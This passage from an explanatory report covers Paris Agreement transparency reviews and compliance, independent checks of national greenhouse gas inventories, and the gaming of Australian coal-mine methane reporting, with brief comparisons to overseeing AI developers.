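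The lead reviewers did not reach agreement on two other matters: how teams should consider progress on the indicators that countries choose for tracking their targets, and what to do when a single report covers more than one target. They asked the secretariat to gather more examples for next time. Considering progress is one of the review's main tasks, and teams had already been doing it for two years.

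### What the compliance committee can do

The Paris Agreement has its own compliance committee of legal, scientific and other experts elected by the parties. It can take up a case when a country asks for help or fails to submit a required target or report, but it cannot impose penalties. It also looks for problems that many countries share.

The committee can show some progress on missing reports. In April 2025, three months after the first deadline, 37 parties had not filed everything required, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). That number fell to 33 by July 2025 and to 14 a year later. It is hard to tell how much the committee's letters contributed, since some governments were simply late. The reasons they gave included armed conflict, staff turnover and not having a working inventory system.

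UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) counts 12 governments that have not answered despite several reminders about missing reports or targets. The committee's members disagreed about naming them publicly. They agreed to invite the 12 to a consultation at the September 2026 meeting and to discuss there whether to name them in the annual report. The committee holds such consultations online because it lacks money.

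The committee has even less power over reports that arrive but are badly wrong. It may take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, but only if the country concerned consents. In July 2026 it had still not decided what counts as significant or persistent. Some members volunteered to draft criteria, and the lead reviewers offered to help, drawing on the recommendations in their reports. A fault can hardly be persistent after a single report, so the provision may have little use until teams have reviewed the second round of reports.

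Under Kyoto, reviewers' findings could lead to a suspension without the country's consent, whereas under Paris a country with a poor inventory faces published recommendations and, if it agrees, a discussion.

### The backlog and the money

The first round of Paris reviews started slowly. Teams completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, with more than 300 experts taking part, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. By March 2026, 130 countries had filed their first report. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the UN climate talks in Antalya, has more recent figures for November: 140 reports, 112 reviews and 80 countries through the public stage. (The talks ended without agreement on the wider pact, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported.)

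That is a much faster pace than in 2025, but 28 countries that had filed were still waiting for a review, and the second reports are due on 31 December 2026. Review reports also take months to appear. By 10 July 2026 the secretariat had run 84 reviews, but the compliance committee had received 43 final reports. Many compilers must have drafted their second report with only a preliminary list of problems in the first.

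The public stage is further behind. In July the committee expected that 108 of the 194 parties would still be waiting for it after the November session. At the recent rate of 37 per session and two sessions a year, getting through them would take until the middle of 2028, but the second round is supposed to start at the end of 2027.

Part of the delay is due to a shortage of money. Reporting and review take the largest share of the secretariat's core budget, but the reviews also depend on voluntary contributions. The lead reviewers welcomed the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 "pending the availability of supplementary resources". They asked developed countries to pay for their own experts' participation and to give extra money for the process as a whole. They also asked every government to release its experts from their normal duties for the whole of a review, including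 preparation and writing-up. A review body for AI would also need employers to release their experts, and those employers would probably be more reluctant to do so.

The secretariat has looked for cheaper ways to work. In May 2026 a team spent a single week in Kigali reviewing four of the least developed countries: Niger, Burkina Faso, Malawi and Rwanda. The lead reviewers want to repeat this for other poor countries and small islands that are interested.

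They also agreed to trim the simplified reviews in 2027. Staff will check consistency over time for only the latest five years, instead of the whole series. If a country changed its method in 2023 and failed to recalculate 1990 to 2022, the jump would still show within those five years, but an error in the 1990s figures would go unchecked until a full review. Other checks will improve, including those for newly important sources and sources marked "not estimated". If there is money, the secretariat will also test a few AI tools on the long written documents that accompany the tables.

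Many developing countries told the UNFCCC that they received no support to prepare for the review or the public questioning, though international funds had helped them write the report. The Global Environment Facility, the main source of that money, pays by the project. Some funding applications took so long that they delayed both the report and improvements planned for the next one.

### How old are the figures?

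Under the 2018 rules, the latest year an inventory covers may be no more than two years before the year of filing, or three years for a developing country using flexibility. The first reports, due at the end of 2024, therefore had to cover emissions through at least 2022, or 2021 with flexibility.

Review adds to the delay. A country that filed on time in December 2024 and had its review in May 2026 answered questions about emissions at least three years and four months old. If the country used flexibility, the emissions were a year older.

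Developed countries are quicker because they file an inventory every April under the climate convention. Nearly 40 parties had filed their 2026 inventories by 20 May, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026). These inventories cover 2024, so their data was 15 to 27 months old at filing.

This delay is tolerable for climate policy because a country's emissions usually change by a few per cent a year, so the figure for 2024 is a fair guide to 2026. Data that old would be a poor guide to AI models, which developers replace within months.

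### The United States leaves

The United States submitted its first biennial transparency report in December 2024, a month before a new administration began withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. The report does not appear among the 82 that teams had reviewed by May 2026. Now that the country has left, the Paris rules do not require a second report, and the UNFCCC does not list the United States in its table of parties due to file.

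The United States has left the Paris Agreement but still owes an annual inventory under the 1992 climate convention until it leaves that in February 2027, about seven weeks before the 2027 inventory would have been due. When it missed the 2025 deadline, its latest inventory covered emissions only through 2022.

The compliance committee has no authority over a country that is no longer a party, and the convention does not penalize leaving. Other governments lose data that outsiders cannot replace, as well as the chance to question American officials about their figures. The case challenges the idea that reporting holds a government to its promises, since the United States had filed detailed inventories for decades.

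### Does reporting change policy?

Many negotiators call transparency the "backbone" of the Paris Agreement. They argue that a country that must report its emissions will learn where they come from and make better policy. It will also be pushed to keep its promise, because others can see whether it does and it will fear embarrassment. They also expect governments that trust one another's reports to be willing to promise more.

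Climate Strategies' *Transparency Adherence Indices*, by the climate governance researchers Romain Weikmans and Aarti Gupta, measures how well countries reported. It covers the system that governments agreed on in 2010 and started to use in 2014, in which developed and developing countries filed different reports every two years. Weikmans and Gupta used the expert reviews to see which compulsory requirements each country had met, and combined the results into an index for each country.

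Finland ranked highest for reporting among developed countries. The United States ranked lowest, mainly because it had not filed the report due during Donald Trump's first term. Across the countries, reporting did not clearly improve between 2014 and the end of the study. Developed countries reported best on greenhouse gas inventories. They did less well on progress towards their targets and worst on the support they gave to developing countries, which are the two subjects other governments argue about most.

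Participation was lower among developing countries. By February 2020, seven of the twenty largest emitters among them had filed no reports, more than four years after the suggested date. South Africa scored fairly low, although its negotiators had consistently argued for transparency. Some countries got full marks on certain requirements, which led Weikmans and Gupta to ask whether a perfect score meant a country had nothing left to improve.

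They also suggested that the usual theory might have cause and effect the wrong way round, and that governments that already care about the climate may report more fully. The index cannot settle this because it measures reporting, not ambition. A test would also need a measure of ambition, such as the strength of each country's targets or its actual emissions cuts, and a way to tell whether ambition or fuller reporting came first.

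Gupta, van Asselt and colleagues (2025), in *Climate transparency's unmet promises*, make the broader case against the theory, arguing that countries cannot hold each other to account without an agreed standard and someone to judge whether a country has met it, and that the Paris reviews have neither. Their main example is climate finance, which rich countries have reported on under ever more detailed rules. Governments never agreed on what counts as climate finance, so the reports have not settled the arguments about who paid how much.

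The same article contains two more arguments, one stronger than the other. If reporting led to ambition, the countries that report most should have the strongest policies, and the article finds no such pattern. But it cites the index study for this, which did not measure ambition. India made a similar complaint in its own 2021 report, writing that if reporting was meant to raise effort, the developed countries' decades of advocacy "must be deemed to have produced scant results by their own standards". That is a fair point about the promises made for reporting, though it can't show how much less those countries would have done without it.

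Supporters of reporting often tell developing countries that good reports will attract climate finance. Yet Kenya and the Philippines are among the largest recipients and had filed very few reports, while the least developed countries have described their needs at length and still receive too little. Two cases are not a statistical test, but they show that donors have not made good reporting a condition of funding. Gupta and colleagues add that a poor country with tiny emissions may use up its few specialists' time on an inventory when it would rather study floods and droughts.

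Reporting may also influence policy in ways its supporters did not intend. The Paris tables have fields for reference points, base years and indicators, which fit a target such as "40 per cent below 1990" much better than a promise to plant trees or change building codes. India objected during the negotiations that the reporting rules could dictate what kind of target a country chose. Few developing countries have so far adopted a target measured from a past year, so the influence has been weak at best.

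Defenders of the system claim less for it than the theory predicts. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, published by the Center for Global Sustainability in October 2026, calls the first round a solid start. It counts 138 parties that had reported, which it treats as a sign that very different governments take the duty seriously, and it describes the expert reviews as constructive. Its lead author, Trigg Talley, is a former American climate negotiator, so he helped shape the system he is assessing. The brief concedes that the public stage of review has attracted far less attention from governments and campaigners than its designers hoped. This matters for the theory because a review that few people follow is unlikely to embarrass a government.

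C2ES's *Capitalizing On Transparency to Accelerate Climate Action* argues that the lack of penalties is an advantage because it makes for productive conversations. But in the Greek case the threat of suspension led to repairs within months, which suggests that penalties can help, at least with the quality of an inventory. Under Kyoto, though, only countries that had accepted binding limits faced such threats, and China and Brazil probably would not have let foreign experts examine their reports under threat of penalties.

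The evidence that review builds countries' capacity to report is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to set more ambitious targets. Parties reported better coordination, and many found the results of expert reviews useful for spotting gaps. Far more developing countries now file reports than under the old system, and 91 had sent in a first report by June 2026. The reported benefits, though, come mostly from governments' own accounts to the body that runs the process and helps them find money for it. Still, finding a gap, such as a province where nobody has counted the cattle, gives officials useful information whether or not the government changes its target.

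The second round of reports is a better test of whether review improves inventories. Some developing countries had their first review early in 2025, while others will file again before any team has reviewed their first report. If the reviewed countries fix more of their faults than the others, that would be fair evidence that review helps, though the comparison would not be a clean experiment because the secretariat did not choose the order at random. Testing whether review makes targets more ambitious would take longer, since most countries have only just set their targets for 2035.

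## How accurate do inventories prove when checked against other evidence?

Expert reviewers take no measurements, but other scientists check inventories by measuring the gases or by comparing the figures with statistics from another source. Their results suggest that countries with good energy statistics estimate carbon dioxide from fuel quite well, but that official figures for methane and some industrial gases are often too low by a third to a half. The widest gap is in the figures for forests, and it comes mostly from a disagreement over definitions.

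### Measuring emissions from outside

The simplest check needs an aircraft. Suppose all the mines in the earlier coal example lie in one coalfield 100 kilometres wide. A plane measures methane on the upwind side and then on the downwind side, where it finds 15 more parts per billion. The wind blows at 5 metres a second, and the gas has mixed through the lowest 1,500 metres of air:

100,000 m × 1,500 m × 5 m/s × 0.000000015 × 0.67 kg/m³ = about 7.5 kg of methane a second

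The flight's measurement works out to 238,000 tonnes of gas a year. This is close to the 241,000 tonnes from the default factor and well above the 161,000 tonnes from the country's own factor, so the compilers would have reason to recheck their samples. But if the wind really averaged 4 metres a second, the estimate would drop to 190,000 tonnes. The flight also covers only one afternoon, and the mines may release more gas on some days than on others.

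For a whole country, scientists use inverse modelling. They begin with a first guess at the emissions from each area, often taken from the inventory. A computer model of the weather carries these emissions to the places where instruments sample the air, and predicts what the instruments should read. The scientists then adjust the guess until the predictions fit the readings better. A common version looks for the emissions that make this sum as small as possible:

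Σ (measured − predicted)² ÷ (measurement uncertainty)² + Σ (emissions − first guess)² ÷ (uncertainty of the guess)²

The second half of the sum keeps the estimate close to the first guess unless there is good evidence to move it. Suppose the first guess for a region is 100, give or take 50. If the air readings alone imply 200, give or take 50, the best estimate is 150. If they imply 200, give or take 100, the best estimate is 120. Where measurements are few, the estimate stays close to the first guess, so a faulty inventory used as that guess can look more accurate than it is.

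Satellites can measure methane in places without instruments on the ground by detecting the sunlight it absorbs. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026*, instruments such as Europe's TROPOMI cover wide areas often but detect only the largest plumes, above about 5 tonnes an hour. Sharper instruments can detect plumes of 1 tonne an hour, but over smaller areas. A large-scale test found that satellites detect methane accurately (Heath, 2026, *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*).

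Carbon dioxide is harder to check this way because plants and soils absorb and release far more of it than people do. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on alternative statistics, such as a second set of figures on how much coal a country burned.

Both kinds of check depend on evidence that the reporting government does not control. Methane from a mine, for example, drifts into air that others can sample. Outsiders have no similar access to an AI developer's test results, so they would need some other means of checking its reports.

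### Leaks from American oil and gas

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiles the American inventory. For oil and gas, it mostly counts pieces of equipment, such as valves and tanks, and multiplies each count by an emission factor. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, started from whole sites instead. They combined measurements that several teams had made, mainly just downwind of wells and other facilities, and scaled them up to the country. For 2015 they got a total 63 per cent higher than the EPA's:

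| Part of the supply chain | Alvarez and colleagues (Mt of methane) | EPA (Mt of methane) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gathering (moving gas from wells to processing plants) | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Processing | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Transmission and storage | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Local distribution, oil refining and transport | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Total | 13 | 8.1 |

The figures for the last part are identical because the team had too little new evidence to make its own estimate and used the EPA's. The uncertainty ranges of the two totals do not overlap, since the lowest plausible value from the site measurements was about 12 Mt and the EPA's highest was about 10 Mt.

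The team tested its method in nine producing areas where others had estimated emissions using measurements of the air above. The two sets of estimates differed by 11 per cent on average, which was within their uncertainty.

Alvarez and colleagues blame malfunctions for most of the gap. At any moment, a few sites with faults, such as an open tank hatch, release much of the gas. If 95 of 100 sites emit 1 kilogram an hour and the other 5 emit 60, the true average is almost 4 kilograms, but a team that visits ten sites at random will miss all five high emitters more than half the time and report an average of 1. When an infrared camera crew flew over about 8,000 sites, it saw large plumes at roughly 4 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of the sightings were at tank hatches and vents. The crew saw no plumes from the two largest sources in the EPA's inventory, gas-driven control devices and ordinary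 equipment leaks.

The team also checked whether the EPA's factors were simply old. It redid the EPA's calculation for production using recent measurements of individual components, and the total came within about 10 per cent of the official one. Updating the factors would not have closed the gap, because measuring components one at a time missed the big faults. Some of those faults are unsafe to measure up close. Researchers also need an operator's permission to enter a site, and operators with clean sites may be readier to give it. Workers are probably more careful on the day of a visit, too. The team therefore relied mainly on downwind measurements taken with little or no warning to operators.

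The comparison is more encouraging for emissions from gathering. The EPA had largely left them out until researchers measured them, and its estimate for 2015 was close to the independent one.

Later studies also find much more methane than the EPA reports, but they disagree about how much. The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026 Documentation* (2026) cites two estimates for American production, gathering and processing: about 21 Mt a year from Sherwin and colleagues, and 15 Mt from Williams and colleagues. Sherwin's team, which published its results in 2024, used about a million aircraft measurements of sites in six regions with 52 per cent of the country's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas, and simulated the leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. The share of gas that escaped ranged from 0.75 to 9.63 per cent across the regions and averaged just under 3 per cent, roughly three times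 the rate in the official inventory.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that organised many of the studies behind the 2018 estimate, has since surveyed producing regions itself. It puts emissions at more than four times the EPA's figure but calls its results consistent with those of Alvarez and colleagues. The ratios presumably differ because they cover different regions and use different editions of the EPA's estimate.

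Foreign experts reviewed the American inventory under the climate convention during these years, but their reviews did not close the gap. The IPCC's guidelines allow counting equipment and multiplying by emission factors, and the EPA documents its use of this method at length. Reviewers who saw only the documents could hardly have known that the sampled equipment emitted less than the rest.

### Methane in the rest of the world

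The American case is unusual mainly in how much evidence there is. The IEA estimated in 2025 that the world's energy-related methane emissions were about 80 per cent higher than countries had reported to the UN, as quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. The gap was smallest in Europe, where countries report regularly and some producers measure their emissions.

A large part of that gap may come from old or missing reports. In 2023, countries that together produced only 15 per cent of the world's coal reported annual mine methane figures in their inventories. Ember's *Global Coal Mine Methane Review 2026* (2026) concludes that reported figures capture only a fraction of the methane coal mines release.

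The totals for methane from all sources look much closer. For 2023, Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions independently, compares 326 Mt in UN data with 345 Mt from the IEA and up to 392 Mt from a satellite study. The IEA's total is only about 6 per cent above the reported one. But the IEA puts energy-related methane at nearly 150 Mt, and if that is 80 per cent more than the inventories show, they must lack more than 60 Mt from energy alone. The two comparisons are consistent only if the UN data include more methane from farms and waste than the IEA's, or fill gaps that the other comparison left open. A national total can also look sound while its parts are wrong, and a government needs accurate parts to know which leaks to fix.

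Outside checks sometimes support a country's reported figure or suggest that it is too high. China reported about 21 Mt of methane from coal mines, and the IEA estimates 22 Mt. Zhang and colleagues got 21.4 Mt using emission factors they built for individual Chinese mines. A satellite analysis by East and colleagues found only about 14 Mt, a difference nobody has yet explained.

### How much coal does China burn?

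China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes both national and provincial energy data. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated emissions from each set for 1997 to 2010. The provincial figures should have added up to roughly the national one, but for 2010 they came to 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide more. The Maryland Population Research Center's *Hubacek paper questions carbon reporting in China* equates this gap with Japan's annual emissions.

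National data also implied slower emissions growth than provincial data, at 7.5 per cent a year compared with 8.5 per cent, according to Kalter (2012), in *Report Finds Gap in China's Emissions Data*. Over thirteen years, emissions would grow by a factor of about 2.6 at the first rate and 2.9 at the second.

Most of the discrepancy between the national and provincial figures was in coal used for manufacturing and coal washing, the step that removes rock and dirt before sale. Faulty accounting or officials altering their numbers could explain it, and comparing the two data sets cannot show which is right. In 2015, after an economic census, the national statistics bureau raised its figure for coal use in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17 per cent, which moved it closer to the provincial figures.

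The emission factor for Chinese coal was also in doubt. Published estimates of China's fossil-fuel emissions in 2008 differed by 15 per cent. In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015) used two large sets of measurements of Chinese coal and found that a tonne released on average 40 per cent less carbon than the IPCC's default factors implied, partly because the coal contains a lot of ash. They also found that China had used about 10 per cent more energy than its national statistics showed, which partly offset the lower emission factor.

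Berlage reported in *China's emissions 14% lower than IPCC thought* that Liu and colleagues' estimate of China's carbon emissions for 2013 was 14 per cent below other prominent estimates, and that their figure for cement was 45 per cent lower. According to Liu and colleagues, the difference from 2000 to 2013 added up to 2.9 billion tonnes of carbon (10.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide).

Two Chinese researchers disputed this within weeks. *谁的估计更准确？* ("Whose estimate is more accurate?"; Teng and Zhu, 2015) argued that the team had made errors of calculation and comparison, and so had not shown that China's official inventory was too high. Zhu worked at an institute of the government's planning commission, which may have had an interest in defending the inventory. But the paper drew an important distinction between the official inventory and the international databases that supplied most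 of the estimates Liu and colleagues corrected. An error in those databases does not mean that the official inventory contains it.

China's inventories were hard to compare with other evidence partly because there were so few of them. By 2023 China had published inventories for only five years, 1994, 2005, 2010, 2012 and 2014, according to iGDP's *Behind the Data* (2024). The same report found that energy figures from BP and the IEA closely match China's own, but this is weak confirmation because both organisations draw largely on Chinese official statistics.

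International review played little part in any of this, because China went through only the lighter technical analysis until 2025.

### A gas with nowhere to hide

Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) is an inert gas that electricity companies use to insulate high-voltage equipment. Tonne for tonne, it warms the climate about 24,000 times as much as carbon dioxide. It has almost no natural sources and lasts for centuries in the air, so scientists can work out the world's emissions from the rise in its concentration. One part per trillion in the whole atmosphere is about 26,000 tonnes of SF6. The concentration has recently risen by roughly 0.35 parts per trillion a year, so the world emits about 9,000 tonnes a year.

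National inventories account for only about half of global emissions of sulfur hexafluoride, according to Inside Climate News' *US Emissions of the World's Most Potent Greenhouse Gas*. Some of the rest comes from developing countries, which have not had to report the gas and may still leave it out if they use the flexibility that reporting rules allow them.

Countries that do report the gas can also get their figures wrong. The University of Vienna's *Numbers Don't Lie, Do They?* describes an inverse modelling study in which American emissions fell from 1,250 tonnes in 2005 to 480 tonnes in 2021, which was still double what the United States had reported to the UN. The measurements confirmed a steep fall but not the reported level. The unreported half is equivalent to about 6 Mt of carbon dioxide, roughly a thousandth of the country's total greenhouse gas emissions. Inside Climate News reported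 that another study put American emissions of the gas 56 per cent above the EPA's estimate, and that the agency then changed its method to bring the next inventory closer to the measurements.

Germany's environment agency commissioned a check of the national inventory it compiles. Scientists at the Taunus Observatory near Frankfurt had noticed that their SF6 readings were the highest of any European station in an international network, especially when the wind came from the south. Samples from Karlsruhe, further south, contained even more. Goethe University's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2* (2025) describes how the scientists then used inverse modelling to investigate the source. According to *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions* (2025), some other countries regularly compare their inventories with atmospheric measurements and use the results to improve their estimates.

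Atmospheric measurements are probably most useful when inventory compilers use them to check their own figures, because the compilers have the records to find out why the two differ. The measurements provide a total for a region, so the compilers still have to find the leaking equipment or the company that failed to report.

### When is a forest managed?

The largest gap between inventories and outside estimates is in land use, at about 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. LMU's *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025) attributes the figure to a team led by the forest scientist Giacomo Grassi. By comparison, the world emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. The combined national inventories show the world's managed land as a net absorber of carbon dioxide, while scientists' global models show land use as a net source, mainly because of deforestation.

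Most of the gap arises because global models and inventories differ on how much carbon absorption is due to people. Trees grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, and many also benefit from longer growing seasons. Global models count this extra growth as a natural response, even in forests that people harvest. Inventories include it on all land that counts as managed, because field surveys of trees cannot separate the causes of growth. Countries also treat much more forest as managed than the models do (Grassi 2023, *Harmonising land-use flux estimates*).

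A hypothetical country emits 100 Mt of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and regrowth after past logging absorbs 20 Mt. The government classes 30 million hectares of forest as managed, and each hectare absorbs an extra tonne a year because of changes in the air and climate. Its inventory subtracts both amounts and reports net emissions of 50 Mt. A global model subtracts only the regrowth and gives 80 Mt. Both figures can be correct, and the air contains the same amount of carbon dioxide either way.

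Comparing the two causes problems because scientists usually calculate how much the world may still emit using the models' definition, while governments measure their progress with inventories. If every country reached zero net emissions in its inventory, the world would still be emitting billions of tonnes by the models' definition. Grassi makes the two comparable by adding the extra growth in managed forests to the models' results.

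An inventory can also contain real mistakes about forests, such as Chile's unchanging area of regrowth, and the translation would help expose them. However, the models used to check inventories are also imperfect. The *Global carbon budget 2025*, a yearly scientific account of carbon dioxide, reports a large, persistent uncertainty in emissions from land-use change.

### Which errors can review catch?

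Honest errors in inventories fall into four broad groups, and expert review works much better on some than on others.

| Kind of error | Example | What reviewers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor default factors | Gas cookers in Latin America | Ask for a national factor if the source is large |
| Missing sources | Faulty equipment at American gas sites | Spot an empty cell, but not a leak missing from a filled one |
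| Bad statistics | Chinese coal use | Question figures that conflict, if both are public |
| Differing definitions | Managed forests | Check that a country applies its own definition consistently |

Methane emissions measured from gas stoves in Latin America were 6 to 19 times the amount estimated with the IPCC's default factors, according to the IEA. Much of the methane came from steady leaks and from lighting the stoves. Reviewers would seldom question the low default because, as in the coal example, it makes the source look too small to need a higher tier.

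In Colombia, researchers who combined satellite observations with the national inventory found that the country had reported too little methane from energy. The IEA recommends the work as a model for other countries.

Reviewers are better at finding gaps that are visible in a country's report. Once someone else has found a discrepancy, they can press the government to explain it, but they cannot make the government change the figure. They also cannot always tell an honest error from a deliberate choice that makes the country look better.

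### How good are the outside checks?

An outside estimate may be calculated in much the same way as the inventory. The IEA has enough measured data on oil and gas methane for only 27 countries. For the others, it takes emission rates from the United States and scales them by factors such as the age of the equipment and the quality of regulation. For ordinary onshore oil wells in Russia, the world's third-largest emitter of methane from fossil fuels, it multiplies the American venting rate of 0.34 per cent by 1.8 to get 0.61 per cent. A difference between Russia's inventory and the IEA's estimate could therefore mean that either is wrong.

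Measurements have already changed some of these estimates. The Environmental Defense Fund's satellite, MethaneSAT, observed 23 producing regions in 16 countries from March 2024 until it stopped working in June 2025. The IEA afterwards lowered its emission rates for Algeria, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates, and raised those for China and Uzbekistan.

Satellites also observe some places much better than others. Clouds hide much of Venezuela and the tropics, snow and ice make Russia hard to observe, and offshore platforms are difficult as well. Even in the Middle East and Australia, which have some of the best coverage, TROPOMI can take a usable reading only every three to five days, and analysts have to estimate emissions in between.

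Outside estimates of methane from abandoned oil and gas wells differ so widely that they would be little use for correcting an inventory. Lei and colleagues estimated 0.4 Mt from 4.5 million wells in 2022, while the IEA's figure is around 3 Mt.

Better instruments could also make a country seem to be leaking more methane when observers are only seeing more of it. Carbon Mapper, a non-profit, has just put a second methane satellite, Tanager-2, into orbit, and Schmeisser and Gordon (2026) warn in *The More We Look, the More We Find* that better detection might increase estimates of emissions. Scientists would have to allow for this, just as inventory compilers recalculate past years when they change a method, but they cannot go back and observe a leak that no satellite could see in 2019.

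Still, a satellite can find a particular leak within days, long before an inventory reports the yearly total. UNEP uses satellite data to alert governments and companies to large methane releases. Only 13 per cent of the alerts lead to any response, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). UNEP wants countries to investigate and fix 80 per cent of major leaks by 2030, and ten countries currently meet that target. The IEA calculates that oil and gas emissions would have been about 6 Mt lower if every country had acted on its 2025 alerts within 30 days.

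## How has climate reporting been gamed?

Some errors in greenhouse gas inventories benefit the company or government that makes them. Gaming means using the rules to make reported emissions look better without emitting less. Unlike fraud, such as inventing samples, gaming doesn't have to break any rules.

A wrong number is weak evidence of gaming. The American inventory missed much of the methane from faulty oil and gas equipment, but nobody has shown that the EPA chose its method to get a low total. A motive is also weak evidence, since honest reporters benefit from low figures too. To show gaming, a critic has to establish that the reporter had a choice, took the option that benefited it, and did not cut emissions to match, and that the reporter's own explanation doesn't fit the facts. The case is stronger if the reporter's behaviour changes when the reward does.

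### Coal mines that switched methods

At an open-cut coal mine, methane seeps out over a wide area, so Australian companies estimate it instead of measuring it. Until recently they could choose which method to use. Method 1 multiplies coal output by a default factor for the state. Under Method 2, the company drills boreholes, tests the gas in them and models how much gas the mined ground contained. The results feed into the national inventory.

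In 2021–22, the default estimate for methane emissions from open-cut coal mines was 0.061 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of coal in New South Wales and 0.023 in Queensland. The Climate Change Authority (2023), which advises the Australian government, found that companies used the default for 72 per cent of open-cut methane emissions in Queensland and 26 per cent in New South Wales. It suggested that companies might have an incentive to use the default where it is low and take samples where it is high.

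The choice can be worth a lot of money under the Safeguard Mechanism, a law that limits emissions from sites releasing more than 100,000 tonnes a year. The limits have tightened by 4.9 per cent a year since July 2023. A mine above its limit has to buy credits, while a mine below it receives credits it can sell.

Wright (2024), in *How an accounting shift could conceal millions of tonnes*, a report for the think tank Ember, traced three mines that switched to their own samples:

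- Hunter Valley Operations in New South Wales switched in 2015. Its reported emissions dropped by 600,000 tonnes a year.
- Maules Creek, also in New South Wales, belongs to Whitehaven. The company's own factor was 65 times lower than the state default.
- Caval Ridge in Queensland, which BHP half owns, switched in 2021. Its reported emissions per tonne of coal, including those from diesel, halved while output rose by a million tonnes.

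Wright estimates that the three mines together have reported about 8.5 million tonnes less since 2016 than the defaults would have given. The gap at Caval Ridge in 2024 was about 460,000 tonnes. At A$35 a credit, that would be worth about A$16 million a year if the mine's limit stayed the same.

These comparisons are made against the default, which may itself be wrong. Even honest sampling can distort the total when companies choose whether to do it. Suppose two mines each dig 10 Mt of coal. One releases 0.02 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of coal and the other 0.10, so together they emit 1.2 Mt. The default is 0.06, the average of the two. If only the cleaner mine switches from the default to sampling, it reports 0.2 Mt and the other still reports 0.6 Mt. The inventory then omits a third of the emissions, though neither company has reported anything false.

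This could explain some of Queensland's figures but not those of New South Wales, where all open-cut mines have switched, according to IEEFA, an energy finance think tank. In 2023–24 their reported methane per tonne of coal was 80 per cent below the default. Either the default, which goes back to a 1993 study, was about five times too high for these mines, or their samples are missing gas.

There are reasons to doubt the gas samples. The rules require as few as three boreholes, and the Climate Change Authority doubted that three are enough for deep modern mines. At the Mount Pleasant mine, the operator used samples that a previous owner had collected 12 years before mining began. At BHP's Mount Arthur, the state environment regulator noted that correcting for nitrogen in the samples would double the company's emissions factor, to 0.004, but it was still not confident in the revised figure.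 The state approved the mine's extension in April 2025 on condition that BHP update its gas model.

Company reports agree best with outside measurements where companies have the least choice in how they estimate emissions. Underground mines must measure the methane in their ventilation shafts, and the Climate Change Authority found that their reports generally agreed with two satellite studies. Hail Creek, an open-cut mine in Queensland, used the default, and its owners reported 0.5 Mt a year for the whole site. The satellite estimates of its methane alone were 1.1 and 5.8 Mt. They differ by a factor of five, so neither is a reliable figure for one mine, but both are well above the reported total.

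Researchers then flew over Hail Creek with instruments. Their announcement (Medianet, 2025) describes this as the first successful check of its kind on an open-cut mine in Australia. Scaled up to a full year, their measurements implied emissions three to eight times what the mine had reported. The mine's owner, Glencore, switched to sampling in 2024, and the reported methane rose more than 3.5 times. Hail Creek is the only Queensland mine whose figure rose after a switch. At three others, including Caval Ridge, the new figures averaged 96 per cent below the default.

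Glencore describes Method 2 as the most accurate regulated method available for these mines, though the rules also include a stricter Method 3 that nobody uses. An industry group told the Climate Change Authority that companies that estimate their emissions are not withholding information. Low figures can also have a natural cause, since shallow coal often contains little gas, but scientists have found plenty of gas in some of Queensland's shallow seams. According to the University of Queensland's *Methane emissions reported by coal miners to significantly increase with regulatory changes*, mines that stop using the default could report around four times as much methane if their samples are representative.

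Audits by the Clean Energy Regulator, the government agency that enforces the rules, also support the companies. Its *NGER thematic audit program* examined seven mines that used Method 2 and had not recently passed another audit. The auditors found no problems with boreholes or sampling. Four audits found other mistakes, such as applying a gas model to ground outside the area it covered, but none required a correction to past data. Some of the mistakes had made emissions look too high. The audits are good evidence that these companies followed the rules, but they can't show whether the rules produce accurate emissions figures, because the auditors checked documents and calculations and did not measure methane in the air.

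Wright's report overstates its case in places. It says companies can sample without independent review, but the industry guidelines require a documented peer review. Its most extreme example is the Carmichael mine, whose planning documents contain a factor 135 times lower than the current default, but IEEFA lists Carmichael among the mines that used the default in 2023–24. The mine received 351,232 credits that year, which IEEFA values at A$12.3 million, without doing anything to cut its emissions.

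The pattern across the two states is fairly good evidence that companies chose the method that suited them, but not that any particular company drilled in the wrong places on purpose. To find that out, someone would have to measure the air over the mines that now report almost no methane.

The Australian Government (2024) has since required open-cut mines under the Safeguard Mechanism to stop using the state default, in stages from July 2025. Wright objected that this would push more mines into a sampling method that the Climate Change Authority had wanted reviewed urgently. According to DCCEEW's *National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting (NGER) Scheme 2025 Consultation Outcomes Paper* (2025), the government is reviewing that method, including the minimum number of boreholes and how to keep samples unbiased. Some companies had already finished drilling under the old rules.

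### Factories that earned more from waste than it cost to destroy

The evidence of gaming is stronger for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is used in air conditioners and to make plastics. Tonne for tonne, HFC-23 warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell the credits to industrialised countries.

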